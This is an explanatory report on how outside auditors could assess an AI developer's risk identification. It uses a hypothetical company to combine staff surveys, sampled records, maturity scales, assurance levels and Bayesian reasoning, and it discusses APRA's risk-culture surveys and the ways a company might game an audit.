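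To find out how common such an experience is, the auditor needs to ask people who did not volunteer. If a former employee of Tarnwell said that managers had ignored a warning, the auditor could pick 30 people at random from everyone who did similar work and ask each whether a manager had left one of their warnings unanswered in the past year. If only two say yes, the former employee's experience may have been unusual, but if 20 do, the problem is widespread.

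The July letter is a different kind of lead, because it suggests that many staff doubt the existing plans for automated AI research, a risk that several companies' frameworks already cover. An auditor could ask the signers at one company whether they had raised the matter internally first. Any who had should be able to point to a message, and the auditor could then check who replied.

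## Combining surveys with documents in an audit

A survey shows an auditor where staff see problems, and dated records help show whether the staff are right. Starting with the survey saves a lot of work, because the answers can direct the auditor to a few hundred tickets and messages out of millions. After reading those, the auditor can judge how far to trust the rest of the answers.

### The audit in seven steps

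A full audit of risk identification at Tarnwell could run as follows:

1. Write down the criteria and the planned tests.
2. Read the policies, the risk register and the minutes.
3. Survey all staff.
4. Choose interviewees and records, mostly where the survey results are weak.
5. Trace selected risks from the first warning to the decision.
6. Investigate conflicts between what people said and what the records show.
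7. Report the results, including anything that remains unclear.

The criteria come first so that the auditor cannot fit them to the results, a risk in the Boeing review. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, where the auditor records the questions, the measures and the standard for success before seeing any results. One criterion for Tarnwell might be that at least 80% of a random sample of written doubts received a reasoned reply within 30 days. The 80% threshold is a judgement call, but Tarnwell can challenge it before the audit begins. The auditor should still be able to add tests as problems emerge, and should label them as additions.

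Reading the documents before the survey lets the auditor write questions that use the company's own names for its committees and reporting channels. The auditor also learns what is supposed to happen when an employee raises a doubt, and can then ask staff whether it does.

For the fourth step, suppose staff in three Tarnwell teams are much less likely than other staff to say they get replies. The auditor reads a random sample of 40 tickets about possible risks from those teams and another of 40 from the other teams.

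| | Tickets last year | Tickets read | No reasoned reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weak teams | 100 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| All other teams | 300 | 40 | 8 (20%) |

Of the 80 tickets sampled, 32 (40%) had no reasoned reply. That figure is higher than the estimated rate for the whole company, because half of the sample came from teams that wrote only a quarter of all tickets, and 60% of their sampled tickets had no reasoned reply, compared with 20% for the other teams. The company-wide estimate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%.

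About a dozen risks are enough for the fifth step if they come from different places. The auditor could trace three incidents and three recent register entries back to whoever first raised them. The auditor could also follow three doubts from the survey forward to see who answered them. The other three could be risks that competitors published in the past year, for which the auditor would look for the date anyone at Tarnwell first discussed them.

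Before the report is final, Tarnwell should have a chance to correct factual errors, and the auditor should keep any objections Tarnwell raises on file. Brundage and colleagues want every report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The scope statement should list anything the auditor asked for and did not get.

### What the auditor needs to see

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a review of an AI developer into four classes.

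| Class | Examples | Use in an audit of risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Who is supposed to look for new risks |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, request tickets | How the search should run, and when each step happened |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads | How people actually treat a doubt |
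| Technical | Model tests, monitoring systems, system logs | Whether the company's own data already showed a danger |

None of the 24 sources they list is a staff survey, although they recommend anonymous surveys elsewhere as a remedy for self-censorship. A staff survey would fit best in the operational class.

Their "minimalist" review uses only structural sources, which they acknowledge give no insight into safety culture or the experience of staff. An audit of risk identification needs at least the next version up, which adds procedural sources and staff interviews. At Tarnwell, a minimalist review would show only the rule about quarterly meetings and the names of the people who should attend.

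Homewood and colleagues are also writing about compliance reviews, which don't assess whether the company's safety framework is good enough. Since most frameworks don't require companies to search for unknown risks, an auditor of risk identification needs criteria from outside the framework.

### A maturity scale for risk identification

A pass or fail gives a company little idea of what to improve. Homewood and colleagues discuss one alternative, a process maturity framework, which uses a five-level scale to grade how well a company runs a process. They took the general scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) and applied it to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. The last column below is a new and untested adaptation of their example to risk identification.

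| Level | Forecasting, in Homewood and colleagues | Risk identification (adaptation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Little or no forecasting | Staff add risks to the register only after incidents |
| 2. Repeatable | A written process on a regular cycle, with some influence on decisions | A written process for regular searches, with some influence on launches |
| 3. Defined and managed | Consistent forecasts that cover emergent capabilities and fully inform decisions | All relevant teams search, serious doubts get reasoned replies, and launch decisions take new risks into account |
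| 4. Sustained | Regular outside feedback and measures of accuracy | Regular outside searches, and measures such as the time from warning to decision |
| 5. Optimised | Consistently excellent accuracy that a reviewer can recalculate | Outsiders seldom find a serious risk that the company missed, and an auditor can recalculate its measures |

Companies often aim for level 3, since not every process needs to be excellent. Tarnwell, with its quarterly reviews and unanswered tickets, would be at level 2.

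The adaptation is weakest at level 5. A reviewer can measure the accuracy of old forecasts by comparing them with what happened, but there is no complete list of risks to check a firm's risk identification against. Outsiders who find nothing new may have searched badly, so an auditor should be slow to award that level.

Homewood and colleagues think a maturity framework is probably more than a compliance review needs and would be expensive to create. The cost should be manageable for a single process. The greater danger is that a company writes more procedures to reach the next level but finds no more risks than before.

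### How much assurance, and at what cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Typical length | Staff interviews and culture | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Key staff explain governance and reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
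| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Staff across several functions explain how they make decisions in practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Auditors can interview all relevant staff, and they assess safety culture across functions | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several independent teams interview staff at short notice, and whistleblowers can earn rewards | Several million dollars a year |

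At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documents and practice. AAL-1 is therefore unsuitable for auditing risk identification, where such gaps are the main concern. An AAL-2 audit can detect these gaps in the areas the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

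Only AAL-3 explicitly includes a culture assessment. A January 2026 estimate was that this level might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Auditors have little reason to wait until then to survey staff. AAL-3 is difficult mainly because it requires full access to every model and continuous monitoring of the company's computing, and a staff survey requires neither.

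A survey would also add little to the cost of AAL-2. If 700 of Tarnwell's staff each spend 15 minutes on it, it takes 175 working hours. If the auditor spends 200 hours on design, piloting and analysis at an assumed $300 an hour, that costs $60,000, or 6% of a $1 million audit.

### When the survey and the records disagree

Survey results and records can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations.

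| Survey | Records | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The company searches well, it shaped both results, or everyone shares a blind spot | Outside specialists list risks without seeing the register |
| Good | Bad | Managers answer doubts aloud, or staff gave answers meant to please | Ask both people involved in a doubt, separately, how it ended |
| Bad | Good | Many people never file their doubts, a recent event hurt morale, or someone tidied the records | Check who files tickets, and compare the records with backups |
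| Bad | Bad | The search is weak, or the company is in upheaval | Trace several doubts to find where they stop |

Suppose 82% of Tarnwell's staff say that managers reply when they raise a risk, but only nine of 40 written doubts (about 23%) have a reasoned reply on file. An auditor would learn more by taking 20 of the 31 doubts without a reasoned reply on file, and asking the employee and the manager separately what the answer was, than by averaging the two figures. The average, 52%, would not describe anything at Tarnwell. If the two accounts match in 16 cases, Tarnwell mostly has a record-keeping problem, which it should still fix because the reasons will be lost when those people leave. If the accounts seldom match, the survey was too favourable and the auditor should give its other good results less weight.

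Suppose only 45% of survey respondents say that managers reply, while 36 of the 40 written doubts have a good answer on file. The auditor should count how many people wrote the 40 doubts. If they all came from 12 senior engineers, the records show only how Tarnwell treats those engineers. The auditor could interview people who have never filed a ticket to learn whether they had doubts and what they did with them.

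The best time to pay for an outside search is when the survey and the documents both give good results, because the same risks could still be missing from both.

When the survey and the documents both show problems, more measurement is mostly a waste of money. The auditor should find out where employees' doubts stop being passed on, for instance at one overloaded manager or a committee that no longer meets. If a launch is close, the board needs to hear about the problem before the final report is ready.

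### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each result should change the auditor's mind. Imagine 200 companies, of which 100 search well for new risks and 100 do not. Before seeing any evidence, the auditor gives each company a 50% chance of searching well. Suppose that 80% of the companies that search well get a favourable survey, as do 50% of the others. (All these rates are invented.) The chance that a company with a favourable survey searches well is then:

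80 / (80 + 50) = 62%

A favourable survey is only weak evidence here that a company searches well for new risks, because 50% of poor searchers get one too, compared with 80% of good searchers. The ratio of these rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.80 / 0.50, or 1.6.

Suppose the auditor also tests a sample of records, and 80% of good searchers pass but only 20% of poor ones do. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 4. If the test and survey results are independent within each group, 64 of the 80 good searchers with favourable surveys pass, along with 10 of the 50 poor ones. The chance that a firm with both favourable results is a good searcher rises to 64 / 74, or 86%. The same method works for all four combinations of survey and test results.

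| Survey | Records | Companies that search well | Companies that do not | Chance that the company searches well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 64 | 10 | 86% |
| Good | Bad | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| Bad | Good | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Bad | Bad | 4 | 40 | 9% |

In this table, the records count for more than the survey only because the example assumes they separate the two kinds of company better.

The 86% also assumes that the survey and the record test err independently. If some companies coach their staff before the survey and then choose which records the auditor reads, poor searchers with favourable surveys would pass the record test more than 20% of the time.

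| Poor searchers with good surveys that pass the record test | Chance after two good results |
|---|---|
| 10 of 50 (independent) | 86% |
| 20 of 50 | 76% |
| 40 of 50 | 62% |

In the last row, poor searchers pass as often as good ones, so the record test adds nothing to the survey. A third or fourth source that the company had also shaped would add nothing either. The auditor learns more from drawing one sample directly from the ticket system than from reading any number of files that Tarnwell selected.

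### Australia's risk culture surveys

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), has shown that an outsider can run a staff survey across an industry. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* describes how the regulator began with ten general insurers in March and April 2021. APRA sent about 40 questions to all of their roughly 11,600 employees, kept the answers anonymous, and gave each insurer a report comparing it with the others. The average response rate was 62%. APRA discarded the answers of the 20% of respondents who failed a question checking whether they were paying attention, which left usable answers from about half of the staff.

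Later that year APRA invited about 165,500 employees of 18 banks and other deposit-takers to take the survey. *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, published by APRA, reports response rates of 42% at the five largest banks and 59% at the rest. Only 6% to 7% of respondents failed the attention check. By November 2022 the surveys had gone to more than 230,000 people at 61 firms, according to *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services* (Libatique, 2022).

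APRA calls the banks' response rates "fairly high", although more than half of the staff at the largest banks did not answer.

Three-quarters of bank executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives were also eight points more likely than staff without management duties to say that it was safe to speak up. At the ten insurers, by contrast, legal, risk and compliance staff were among the most positive groups, so an auditor should not assume which group will complain.

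APRA found that, for most banks, the areas where staff gave low scores were often ones its supervisors had already identified as weak. This is encouraging because the supervisors had reached their view through other work, although APRA made the comparison itself and knew both sets of findings, so the test was not blind. However, a survey that mostly confirms known problems adds little. The most valuable results would be low scores in areas where supervisors had not noticed a problem.

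The questions were poorly suited to finding new risks. APRA published 32 core statements, none of which prompts employees to name a risk. One is "It is safe to speak up in my part of the business." Another is about whether employees have "a clear understanding of the emerging risks" around them.

APRA warns that a survey alone is not enough to judge a firm's risk culture. Publishing results anonymously also limits what outsiders can learn from them. In 2025 an independent review of ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, identified underlying reasons why its weak risk governance had persisted. FST's *ANZ accepts CEU with APRA finding root causes of risk failings unresolved* (2025) reports that APRA raised the extra capital the bank must hold from A$750 million to A$1 billion. The public cannot tell whether ANZ's staff had pointed to these problems four years earlier, because APRA published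 the 2021 survey results without naming banks.

### Ownership, timing and publication

The auditor should own the survey, as APRA does, because the owner chooses the questions, holds the answers and decides what to publish. If Tarnwell owned it, the company could drop a question on which it had scored badly the year before. The contract should also let the auditor export tickets and register histories directly from Tarnwell's systems. Tarnwell may have good reasons to withhold some files, such as those containing model secrets. If it refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, meaning that the refusal counts against the company.

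One proposal is to assess slow-changing matters, including safety culture, in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a release or a serious incident. Homewood and colleagues warn that regular reviews can produce "review-time behavior", in which staff change their habits for a few weeks. Tarnwell's auditor could survey staff in the same month each year but take the records from weeks picked at random throughout the year. Tarnwell would learn which weeks were picked only after they had ended, so staff couldn't change their behavior just for those weeks.

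Homewood and colleagues list several options for publication:

- nothing
- a statement that the review took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report with the company's planned actions

Secrecy may make managers and staff more cooperative, but it gives outsiders no assurance, and a bare statement gives them very little. A summary by the auditor is the best compromise for most audits of risk identification. It should include the survey questions, the response rate, separate results for executives and safety staff where the groups are large enough to keep individuals anonymous, and the number of records the auditor read. The board should get the full report.

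### The role of internal audit

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues argue that AI developers should consider one. Internal auditors know the company well, can review confidential information without it leaving the company, and are still there a year later to check whether managers fixed a problem.

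Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too close to the company to give credible assurance by itself. The two positions are compatible, since Tarnwell's internal auditors could check every month whether doubts get replies, while the outside auditor runs the annual survey and retests a sample of the internal auditors' work. Gomez and colleagues consider a similar mix the best balance, with a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists.

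Two of the tests they suggest suit risk identification well. One is to look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a development or deployment decision. The other is to check whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent recorded in the minutes.

Their method for planning audits has a weakness, though. Internal auditors usually start from the risk register and spend most of their time on the largest risks, so a danger missing from the register gets no attention. Gomez and colleagues give five examples of things to audit for the risk that criminals use a model for cyberattacks, from tests of the model's abilities to incident response. All five concern a risk the company already knows about. Tarnwell's board should therefore make the search for new risks a separate item in the audit plan.

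From 15 December 2026, internal auditors who follow the IIA's standards must also meet a minimum standard when they audit behavior at work. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) covers people's observable actions, decisions and interactions, which are easier to audit than "culture".

The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) suggests combining survey figures with focus groups and reports from speak-up channels. It also advises keeping data on behaviour separate from data on its causes and results. At Tarnwell, the number of people who raise doubts would describe behaviour, the time they have to investigate odd results would be a cause, and the share of incidents whose cause was already on the register would be a result. If fewer people raised doubts in the year they lost that time, the board would have a good idea of what to change.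 The guide's suggestions are optional, so a company can meet the standard without surveying anyone.

### Gaming the audit

A common objection is that companies will learn to score well without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues raise it themselves as Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to track. This can happen with records as well as surveys. For example, Tarnwell could answer every doubt with the same polite paragraph, or ask each team to file ten trivial risks a quarter.

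The objection is strong against any audit that ends in a single score, but weaker against measures that are hard to improve without doing the work. A manager can raise the share of staff who say they feel free to speak by giving a warm talk the week before the survey. Raising the share of doubts that get a specific, reasoned reply requires someone to read the doubts and think about them. Even if Tarnwell does that only to impress the auditor, its engineers still get answers. The auditor has to read the replies as well as count them.

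Some unpredictability also helps. Tarnwell should know the criteria in advance, because it would be unfair to fail a company on criteria it had never seen. But it does not need to know which weeks, teams or tickets the auditor will pick. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the goals stable while changing the methods.

Faking every source at once would be difficult. Tarnwell would have to coach hundreds of people, invent tickets that match the server logs, and prepare interviewees the auditor had chosen at random, and any of those people could reveal the scheme. A determined company might still manage it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud, so an auditor with only a few months at Tarnwell should state in the report that its conclusions assume the company did not try to deceive the auditor.
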